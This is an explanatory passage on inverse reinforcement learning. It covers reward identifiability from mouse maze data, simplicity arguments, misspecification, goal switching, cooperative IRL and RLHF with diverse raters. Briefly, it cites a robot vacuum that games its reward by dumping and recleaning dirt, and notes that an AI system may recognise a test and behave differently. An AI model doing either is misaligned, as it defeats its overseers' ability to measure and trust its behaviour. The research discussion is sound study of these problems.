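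These reward functions all predict the same action probabilities, so they have the same held-out log-likelihood on any record from the same maze, and recording the animal for longer doesn't help distinguish them. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but a policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. PRISM's model of the labyrinth has 508 rewards for each goal, and even a perfectly known policy would supply only 381 independent probabilities, which is 127 too few to determine the rewards.

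### One choice, three reward functions

Suppose an animal at a fork goes left to A with probability 0.9 and right to B with probability 0.1, then stays there permanently. The discount factor is 0.9.

If V is zero everywhere, A and B both have a reward of zero, and the animal goes left only because it dislikes turning right. If V(B) is 10 and V is zero elsewhere, B has a reward of 10 − 0.9 × 10, or 1 per step, while A has none. The animal would then prefer to be at B, but turning right has a reward of −11.30, which outweighs the benefit of getting there. If turning in either direction has a reward of zero, A's reward must be 0.24 per step higher than B's.

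To tell these reward functions apart, an experimenter could swap A and B, so that left leads to B. The last column of the table shows how often the animal would then go left, if it knew about the swap.

| Reward function | Turning left | Turning right | Each step at A | Each step at B | Left turns now | Left turns after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V zero everywhere | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
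| V(B) = 10 | −0.11 | −11.30 | 0 | 1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Free turns | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 90% | 10% |

The same freedom affects published reward maps. On the explore map that Ke and colleagues inferred, a mouse got a reward of 0.7 for arriving at the water port, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. They attributed the high reward for leaving to the 90-second wait. But with their discount factor of 0.95, lowering V at the port by 0.63 changes these rewards to 1.30, 0.37 and 0.37 without changing any predicted move. The mouse then gets a large reward for arriving and no more for leaving than for staying.

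This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that reward functions related in this way rank all policies identically, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. In the table, going left is 2.20 better than going right in every row, so an observer who only wanted to know the best route in this maze could use any of the three rows.

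### What narrows the choice

The observer can assume that reward depends only on where the animal is. Only the "free turns" row fits that assumption. But the reward at the fork is still unknown, because the animal spends exactly one step there whatever it does.

Cao and colleagues show exactly when this assumption is enough. Two places are linked if the animal can reach both in one step from the same place. When the outcome of every action is certain, the observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant added everywhere, if and only if chains of these links connect all the places.

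In the labyrinth, whether an observer can tell some rewards apart depends on whether the mouse can stand still. A mouse that moves to a neighbouring node at every step alternates between odd and even levels of branching. An extra reward at every even level would come every second step whatever route the mouse took, so it would not affect the mouse's choices and the observer could not detect it. The four actions that Ashwood and colleagues allow include staying put, which removes this problem because a mouse could collect the extra reward more often by staying at an even level. Their maps also assume that rewards depend only on place, which leaves fewer rewards that fit the same actions than if each action had its own reward. But if that assumption is false, a turning habit will look like a preference for certain places.

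Watching the same animal in a second environment can test that assumption. Suppose the animal at the fork goes left 60% of the time after the swap. The log-odds of going left have fallen from 2.20 to 0.41. The average of these two values, 1.30, measures the animal's preference for turning left, and half their difference, 0.90, measures its preference for A over B. The animal therefore has a habit of turning left and also values A at about 0.10 more per step than B.

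Cao and colleagues proved that two environments, or two discount factors, are enough to identify the reward function up to a constant if they differ in the right way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test that a computer can run. The "experts" are agents with the same reward function but different environments or discount factors. For two versions of a maze with 127 nodes and four actions, there are 254 unknown values of V, one per node in each version, and 508 equations relating them. The reward is identifiable exactly when 253 of the equations are independent, which leaves only the added constant undetermined, and that constant never affects behaviour.

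The test also works for more than two experts, and it is easier to pass if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Even when two experts fail it, their behaviour may be enough to train an optimal agent for a third environment. But if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. With several goals, the observer must also compare the same goal in both mazes without being told when it was active.

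Using two discount factors in a single maze is less promising. Rolland and colleagues show that this works under exactly the same condition as observing a single expert whose rewards depend only on place, so it would fail for a mouse that never stands still. Experimenters also have no simple way to set a mouse's discount factor, whereas they can move walls.

An observer can get similar evidence from one agent with a known deadline, because the agent's choices change as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can then identify a reward function up to a constant if it stays fixed over time, the actions lead to varied enough paths, and the observer knows the value of each final state.

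Some rewards cannot be inferred, however many experts we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with a variable that changes on its own, such as the weather or the time of day. A mouse may enjoy dawn more than midnight, but it cannot make dawn come sooner, so we cannot learn this preference from its choices. We can still predict its behaviour without knowing the preference, but we would need to know it to judge how well off the mouse is.

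Rawat and Rust review several newer conditions for identifying rewards. One is that the reward of a single "anchor" action is known in every state. A study of people reading serialised fiction used stopping reading as the anchor and assumed its reward was zero. For a mouse, the obvious anchor is standing still, but that would mean assuming that standing at the water port has no value. Another recent result replaces the anchor with a known policy whose average reward is zero in every state. A third shows that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly but get both the rewards and its predictions for a changed environment wrong. Some of those predictions, however, are the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour, so they are safe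 even if the true one is unknown.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a least-squares rule to pick one reward function from the set, and works out how accurately limited data can estimate it. More data will bring the estimate closer to that function, which may not be the animal's own.

### Can simplicity separate goals from mistakes?

All these conditions require the observer to know how the animal turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that requirement in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases.

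A mouse that runs to the water port may want water and plan well, or it may want to avoid water and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what it should. Any reward function fits any policy, since the planner could ignore the reward and always return that policy.

Moving the water does not reveal whether the mouse wants it. A mouse that wants water would follow it to its new place, but so would a mouse that hates water and always picks the route it likes least. Acting on a wrong guess could also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function.

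The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A little more code can then turn the policy into one of three degenerate pairs:

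- a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else

These pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits, so we cannot rule them out by favoring simpler pairs. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible pair also takes little code, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible one, much as a program that searches for a minimum is about as long as one that searches for a maximum.

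The proof depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair, so Armstrong and Mindermann require a language in which the conversions are short. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, partly because a full description of human biases needs so much detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

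This part of the argument has a gap. A sensible pair of planner and reward may be complex, but so is the behaviour it explains, so the pair should be compared with the shortest program that generates that behaviour. If that program already uses goals and planning, specifying the sensible pair may take almost no extra code. The laws of physics are complicated too, and preferring simple explanations has still helped people to find them. On the other hand, the shortest program might simulate neurons and contain nothing that corresponds to a planner or a reward. In that case there might be no true pair to find, though some descriptions would still be more useful than others.

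That reply does not remove the reversed pair, which is still about as simple as the sensible one in either case. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the theorem's authors, compares the two pairs to scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data could separate such theories, but the choice between them makes no practical difference, since either will do for making predictions. The choice between preferences does matter, because someone who wanted to help the mouse would give it water under one account and take the water away under the other.

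Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions that they cannot learn from behaviour. Even the weak assumption that animals do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the possibility that the mouse hates water and always goes to the port by mistake. But it would not rule out the possibility that the mouse follows a fixed routine and wants nothing.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

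An observer who does assume a planner will probably assume one that is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which of these errors the common choice models can tolerate, and found that the model in which the agent always chooses a best action tolerates none.

A softmax over ordinary Bellman values is more robust to errors about how the agent chooses. The inferred reward function has the correct best policies as long as the real agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. The softmax with the soft Bellman equation has no such simple guarantee, because an agent of this kind values having options and may often choose an action that keeps them open, even though another action has a higher ordinary value. To recover the full ranking of policies with either softmax model, the observer must be right about everything except how random the agent's choices are.

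None of these models guarantees the right answer if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong, even slightly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two functions rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the error in either input, they could not guarantee that the inferred reward function would be less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they consider very large.

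In the fork example, suppose the animal's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89 and happens to choose V(B) = 100, with V zero elsewhere. The inferred reward is 11 for each step at B and −91.30 for turning right. With a discount factor of 0.89, the future rewards at B nearly offset the penalty for turning right, and the model correctly predicts 90% left turns. But with the true discount factor of 0.9, going right would be worth 7.70 and going left −0.11, so the inferred reward function implies that the animal should almost always go right.

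This example needs two huge rewards that almost cancel. If turns are free and only places have rewards, the same error in the discount factor makes the observer overestimate the advantage of A by only 11%. The theorem is about the worst case, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid the worst case. But it is hard to find a limit that excludes the misleading reward functions and keeps the true one.

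They also proved that almost opposite reward functions can produce almost identical policies. An animal that barely prefers left and one that barely prefers right will both choose nearly at random, say going left 51% and 49% of the time. With 100 visits, the observed percentage has a standard error of about five points, so chance could easily reverse the inferred preference.

Both kinds of error are likely with mice. Nobody knows a mouse's discount factor, and a mouse still learning the labyrinth does not yet act on the true transition probabilities.

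### Needs, beliefs and mistakes instead of several goals

A switching model infers that some hidden condition changes how the animal acts. It is the researchers who call that condition a goal.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning* replaces changing goals with changing needs. In these models, the body has a set point for something like water, and a drive that grows as the body moves away from that set point. The reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive. Suppose a mouse's drive is the square of the number of drops of water it lacks. If the mouse is four drops short, the first drop gives a reward of 4² − 3², or 7, and the next three give 5, 3 and 1.

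Suppose also that going home is always worth 4, and that each trip ends right after the choice. The mouse then chooses water over home with probability 95% when it is four drops short, 73% when it is three short, 27% when it is two short and 5% when it is one short. An observer who cannot see the shortage would see the mouse pursue water first and then home, even though the rule that assigns the rewards has not changed.

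*Inverse rational control* allows for changing beliefs. It assumes that the animal acts sensibly given its beliefs about the world, which may be wrong, and infers both those beliefs and the reward function from the animal's actions. Suppose a mouse always values a drink at 4.48 and home at 1.83. It knows that the port is empty after a drink, but wrongly believes that the port has a 2% chance of refilling every second. Right after drinking, it chooses the port over home only 14% of the time. After 35 seconds, it believes there is a 51% chance of water and chooses the port 61% of the time. After 90 seconds, it believes there is an 84% chance of water and chooses the port 87% of the time. The mouse seems to lose interest in water and then regain it, although it wants water just as much throughout. It would also make many trips before the 90 seconds were over, as the real mice did.

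The same action can fit different combinations of beliefs and rewards. For example, a 50% chance of a drink worth 4 has the same expected value as a 25% chance of a drink worth 8. To separate beliefs from rewards, the observer must know how the animal's beliefs change, or assume either the beliefs or the rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the reward was easy to assume, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers could then infer how the servers believed the direction of a serve affected their chances, but a mouse in a maze has no such obvious reward to assume.

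The earlier "water" and "home" policies, which go left at the fork 90% and 20% of the time, fit at least four accounts.

| Account | Stretches with 90% left turns | Stretches with 20% left turns |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals | The "water" goal is active | The "home" goal is active |
| One goal, changing need | The mouse is thirsty, so a drink is worth 3.58 and home 1.39 | The mouse is not thirsty, so a drink is worth 0 and home 1.39 |
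| One goal, changing beliefs | A drink is worth 4.48 and home 1.83, and the mouse is 90% sure of finding water | The rewards are the same, but the mouse is only 10% sure |
| One goal, mistakes | Left is worth 2.20 more than right, and the mouse turns the way it intends | The rewards are the same, but the mouse turns the wrong way seven times in eight |

If the hidden condition changes with the same probabilities in all four accounts, any given record is equally likely under each of them. The account with mistakes is contrived, but the turns alone provide no evidence against it.

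The same is true of a whole maze. If the observer treats the hidden label in any fitted switching model as part of the animal's state, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a single reward function, over places and labels together, that produces the same behaviour. This works even for an animal that foresees its label changes. The number of goals the animal has therefore depends on what the observer counts as a goal and what the observer counts as part of the state.

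The accounts make different predictions only if they specify what changes the hidden condition. A mouse's need for water should depend on how much it has drunk, and its belief about the port should depend on what it has found there. If the mouse finds the port empty, it should become less confident of finding water there but stay as thirsty as before. Drinking in the cage should make it less thirsty without changing its belief about the port.

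## What does this mean for learning human values?

People often find it hard to specify what they want a machine to do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. It can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A machine that could work out what people want by watching them would not need a hand-written reward function.

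### Learning by watching

The simplest version of this plan is to infer a person's reward function with IRL and give it to the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning would come to want coffee for itself. An easy fix is to give the robot the permanent aim of getting the person what they want, and have it learn the person's reward function. Second, IRL assumes people act as they would if nobody were learning from them, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare coffee is, and if it asked what the buttons do.

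Their alternative, *cooperative IRL*, is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both players' actions, and θ, a set of numbers describing what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human.

In one of their examples, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot expects the human to act this way and knows nothing about θ beforehand, it will conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It does best to act on the average of the remaining possible values, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes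 one of each instead, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by making one of each, because making two staples would lead the robot to overestimate a slight preference.

θ is fixed in this game, but people's wants change. Suppose the human mostly needs paperclips on half of all days (θ = 0.9) and mostly needs staples on the other half (θ = 0.1). A robot that looks for a single θ will settle near 0.5 and make 50 of each item, worth 50 every day. A robot that knew which kind of day it was would make 90 of the right item, worth 81. Cooperative IRL can represent these changes only if the state includes whatever causes them.

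Averaging can also hide a conflict. Suppose that half the time, someone feels like smoking and accepts 90% of the cigarettes they are offered. The other half, they are trying to quit and accept only 20%. As with the mouse at the fork, a single-goal model would average the two and infer only a slight preference for smoking.

### How people infer each other's goals

People watching others do not assume that goals stay fixed. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman who walks down a street, then suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and hurried off to the next. The researchers tested which kinds of explanation people use.

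Participants watched a dot, which the researchers described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three possible destinations. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. In the first experiment, the animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was to be the alien's goal. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, they saw up to four complete paths to one destination, then predicted whether an alien starting somewhere new would go straight there or detour through a place on the earlier paths.

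Baker and colleagues compared these judgments with four models. All four assume that the alien chooses its moves by a softmax, but they differ in what its goal can be. In the changing-goal model, there is a fixed chance of a new goal after every move. The subgoal model allows one stop on the way to the final destination. The last-move model uses only the latest move. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' average judgments.

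| Model | Current goal (16 people) | Earlier goal (16 people) | Next path (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model did worst in every experiment. It treats any change of direction as a random error, so it may still assign a higher probability to goal A than to goal B after the agent turns sharply towards B.

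The last-move model did nearly as well as the changing-goal model in the first two experiments, because most paths pointed clearly at one destination. The difference came mainly from a few animations where the latest moves fit both goals, A and B. If the alien had gone around the wall instead of taking a shortcut to B through a gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-move model gave them about equal probability.

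The third experiment shows a weakness of changing-goal models. When several paths from different starting points all passed through the same out-of-the-way place, people inferred that the alien meant to go there and would do so again. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of mind, so it expected more arbitrary changes in future. Someone who stops at the same shop on the way home every day plans to stop there, and a machine that treats each stop as a whim will predict their route badly when they start from somewhere else.

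These correlations measure how people attribute goals. They can't show whether people are right, because the researchers drew the paths themselves and there was no real alien whose goal could be compared with people's answers.

People can also learn from someone else's choices without sharing that person's tastes, as the robot in the kitchen has to do. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, scanned the brains of 43 people who watched others play slot machines that paid out in food. Participants never saw the food, but they knew that one player shared their tastes and another had opposite ones. A model that inferred which machine gave which food explained almost every participant's own choices better than a model that copied the players, even when the copying model could reverse the dissimilar player's choices.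 This is easier than learning values, however, because the participants already knew what the players wanted.

### Separating wants from mistakes

A person can also act against a goal they still have. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

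Their own model allows for two kinds of systematic error. One is false belief, such as heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. The other is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its face value, where k measures the agent's impatience. Unlike the usual discount factor, hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change which of two future rewards it prefers as they get closer.

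Suppose that k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. Someone starts out three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café. From there, the doughnut is worth 6/4, or 1.5, and the meal is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, so they set off for the café. Their route passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth only 10/3, or about 3.3, so they go in. Evans and colleagues call an agent *naive* if it doesn't foresee this change and *sophisticated* if it does. A sophisticated agent may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

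Given a set of paths, the model calculates the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error. In one test, an agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, and could account for the trip to the café only as random error.

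The researchers also asked 50 people, and 54% of them thought that the agent preferred the café. They take this as support for the model, but the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. A larger experiment offers better support. When 120 people had already seen the agent choose the café twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation for a later visit to the doughnut shop. Participants who had not seen those earlier choices favoured other explanations, such as the agent not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open. An observer can therefore learn little about someone's values from a single lapse without already knowing something about that person.

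Short-sightedness can also make one goal look like several. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models each person as having a single reward function but planning a different number of steps ahead depending on the situation. The model learns one policy for each planning depth, then a network mixes these policies according to the current state.

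They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's action in situations not used to fit the models.

| Model | Crossing the road | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One reward, foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
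| One reward, foresight that varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying foresight clearly helps, without adding a second goal. But the network that only copied actions predicted people best, so the accuracy figures are not evidence that the inferred rewards are correct.

Kim and colleagues therefore looked for outside evidence in questionnaires. Among drivers, the change in planning depth near another vehicle correlated with impulsivity (r = 0.42) after they controlled for task score. Among pedestrians, the correlation was −0.25, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that impulsive people exaggerate whatever shift most people make, which would explain the opposite signs. However, the drivers' measure was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model, so it is an unreliable guide to how far ahead any one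 driver was planning.

### Many people, one reward model

Developers of chatbots have a similar problem with averages, across people as well as within them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to give each answer a score, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which is a softmax over two options:

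P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Here r is one scoring function for all the raters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when the ratings depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States.

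For example, suppose 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grants, while the other 20% each gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions the grants loses four out of five comparisons, and the reward model scores it 1.39 lower. If the 20% each gained only 2, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, yet the ratings would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot in general reveal the average benefit, however many there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar result for anonymous ratings.

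Training can then exaggerate the majority's view. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), if a share p of raters prefers an answer, the trained chatbot gives it with a probability proportional to p^(1/β) times its original probability. The constant β sets how strongly training discourages changes to the original chatbot. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before training. After training, the chatbot gives the less popular answer 6% of the time if β = 0.5, and about once in a million times if β = 0.1.

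The 2023 remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of scores. A wide range suggests that raters disagree or are judging by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a data set in which half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when it used only the helpfulness ratings, and 77% when it used only the harmlessness ratings. With both together, the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected the conflict without labels for the two standards.

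But a wide range of scores does not show what each group of raters wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) simulates four types of rater. Standard RLHF averaged their preferences, distributional preference learning found only that they varied, and a model with a hidden variable for the type of rater recovered all four reward functions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats a common form of these score ranges as unidentifiable from comparisons alone, and adds rough labels, such as "good", "normal" and "bad", to identify them.

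### Finding groups of raters with EM

The mixture models for animal records carry over almost unchanged, with a rater in place of a record. *MoPLEx* (2026) describes an earlier method, by Chakraborty and colleagues, that uses EM to alternate between assigning groups and refitting the models. In the standard version of such a method, both steps work as they do for animal records, but the likelihood now comes from the rater's comparisons:

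P(a rater's choices under group k) = Π σ(rₖ(chosen answer) − rₖ(rejected answer)), multiplying over all of the rater's comparisons

Here rₖ is the reward model for group k.

Suppose that three raters each make ten choices between a short answer and a detailed one. The first guess is that the two groups are equally large. It also assumes that group 1 picks the short answer 60% of the time and group 2 picks it 40% of the time.

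| Rater | Short answers chosen | Probability of group 1, first round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| Ben | 3 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| Chloe | 9 of 10 | 0.96 | Over 0.999 |

After one M-step, group 1 picks the short answer 81% of the time and group 2 picks it 37% of the time. The fit converges to about 85% for group 1 and 30% for group 2. At those rates, the reward for a short answer is 1.73 higher than for a detailed one in group 1, and 0.85 lower in group 2. A single reward model would make it 0.69 higher for everybody, so Ben would get answers he doesn't like.

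This works only because we know which ten choices each rater made. If the thirty choices were anonymous, we would know only that people picked the short answer 20 times out of 30, and one group would explain that as well as two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related argument that pairwise choices can provide too little information to separate groups, and that raters may need to give richer feedback, such as three-way comparisons. *MoPLEx* uses rankings of several answers. One person's ranking of four answers contains six comparisons that must all come from the same group.

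Sorting raters into groups also assumes that each rater applies one standard throughout, just as a mixture model assumes that a mouse keeps one goal for a whole record. Some newer methods relax this assumption. In *MiCRo* (2025), the weight of each group depends on the prompt, so one standard can dominate for medical questions and another for jokes. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several reward models, with weights that depend on the behaviour being compared, partly because individual raters contradict themselves. In simulated robot tasks, this predicted preferences more robustly than a single reward model. But the training includes a penalty that keeps all the reward models in use, so the number in use is not evidence of how many standards the raters have.

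Other methods don't use groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each rater a personal blend of a few shared reward functions, much as dynamic IRL blends goal maps. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains one model to infer a new person's reward function from a handful of their choices. A chatbot could then answer Ana briefly and Ben at length. This works well when people want different things for themselves, but it doesn't help when one person wants two incompatible things.

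### Which goal is the person's own?

Suppose a switching model fits a smoker's behaviour well and finds two goals, to smoke and to quit, with the goal of smoking active 70% of the time. A machine designed to help the smoker could order cigarettes or nicotine patches. The 70% doesn't determine which it should order, because it measures how often the person acts on the goal of smoking, not how much either goal matters to them.

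One answer is to go by what people choose. Economists have long inferred preferences this way, by assuming that people's choices maximise the rewards they expect, as Rawat and Rust describe. This keeps a machine from overruling people based on its guesses about their values. On this view, a smoker who keeps buying cigarettes wants them, all things considered. But a smoker who calls every cigarette a mistake is disputing the assumption of rationality, and saying that their choices are poor evidence of their preferences.

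Another answer is to go by what the person would endorse after reflection. Evans and colleagues lean this way when they treat giving in to temptation as a bias and take preferences to be what remains once the discounting is removed. This seems right for the smoker who regrets smoking. But the model only estimates how much someone discounts the future. The researchers decided to call the discounting a bias, and someone who says they would rather enjoy today than live to ninety may mean it.

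Behaviour can provide some evidence about what a person endorses if the observer looks at choices that restrict the person's later behaviour. The sophisticated agent makes such a choice when it takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. Smokers do the same when they throw away their cigarettes, whereas few people take steps to stop themselves from quitting. This asymmetry suggests that these smokers endorse quitting, and a model fitted only to when they smoke would miss that. This evidence is not conclusive, because someone might throw away their cigarettes just to please their family.

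A machine could also ask people what they want, and cooperative IRL leaves room for such questions and for explanations. A smoker can say in one sentence whether they want to quit, which years of purchases leave unclear. But the smoker might answer differently after a coughing fit than at a party, and people also say what they think they ought to say. The machine would need a theory of when to trust people's answers, just as it needs one for their actions.

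Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that this difficulty would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. He imagines having a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and using it to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and thinks it is still wide open. The table would already include the person's answer to every possible question, so asking more questions would add nothing.

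This is because predicting behaviour doesn't show what to change about it. A machine with a perfect model of the smoker could imitate the smoker exactly. To do better, it needs an error model, which specifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". More accurate predictions cannot select the right error model, because a model that treats smoking as a mistake and one that treats the attempts to quit as a mistake can predict the same behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that simplicity does not single out the right combination of goals and planning.

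Christiano also doubts that better science will necessarily settle what a person really wants. He argues that people are not simply rational agents with some noise added, and that cognitive scientists may find that the question is not well defined. Even then, some answers would be better than others. A machine has a stronger justification for helping the smoker quit if the smoker asked for help than if the machine concluded on its own that they should quit.

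He thinks IRL works well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and simple assumptions about their errors are nearly right. He expects it to fail for tasks like designing a city. But even a simple choice can be hard to interpret. The smoker has only two options, and which one is the mistake depends on which of the two goals we assume.

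## Can an AI system's goals be inferred from its actions?

Researchers can record the choices of an AI system much as they record those of a mouse. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the answer. For an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by running commands and using the internet, the state also includes everything it has done so far. Researchers can fit a softmax policy to these choices and test it on held-out records.

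Researchers can also restart an AI system from the same moment hundreds of times, change one fact between runs, and examine the internal activity behind each choice, which is impossible with a mouse. But an AI system, unlike a mouse in a labyrinth, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently because of it.

### Recovering a chatbot's reward

When researchers train a language model with RLHF, they know the true reward function, which they don't with animals. They can infer a reward from the trained model's answers and check whether it agrees with the one used in training.

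In theory, the inference is simple. Training usually favours answers with high rewards but penalises departures from the original model. The best possible policy is then

π(answer | prompt) = π₀(answer | prompt) exp(R/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the original model's policy, R is the reward for the answer, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The worm model has the same form, with a worm's passive drift in place of the original policy. Solving for the reward gives

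R = β log [π(answer | prompt) / π₀(answer | prompt)] + β log Z

Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the probability of a polite answer from 10% to 40% and lowers the probability of a rude answer to the same prompt from 30% to 10%. The polite answer's reward must then be higher than the rude answer's by 0.1 × (log 4 − log(1/3)), or about 0.25. The last term is unknown but the same for every answer to a prompt, so an observer can compare the rewards of two answers to one prompt but not of answers to different prompts. The formula also turns any change in behaviour into a reward, even a change caused by a fault in the training.

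Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt to infer the goals of two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to write less toxic text, then fitted a reward function that scores non-toxic text above toxic text. On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the reward function inferred for the smaller model classified 84% correctly, and the one for the larger model classified 89% correctly.

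These figures are less informative than they look. Both inferred rewards matched the labels slightly better than the true reward did, but a perfect copy of the true reward would have made the same mistakes and matched them no better. The fitting process must have used other information about toxicity, probably from the labelled sentences that the researchers used as examples. Training also changed the larger model's behaviour too little to reveal much about the reward, lowering its toxicity on one test only from 0.068 to 0.061.

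When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a useful sign of faulty training. But without the true reward for comparison, an observer could not tell whether the training or the inference had failed.

The researchers also compared versions of the inferred reward from different stages of the fitting. Eight versions classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly rewarded non-toxic text and others mainly penalised toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that this variety reflects differences in human preferences, but since all eight versions came from the same fit, it more likely reflects how loosely the data constrain the reward.

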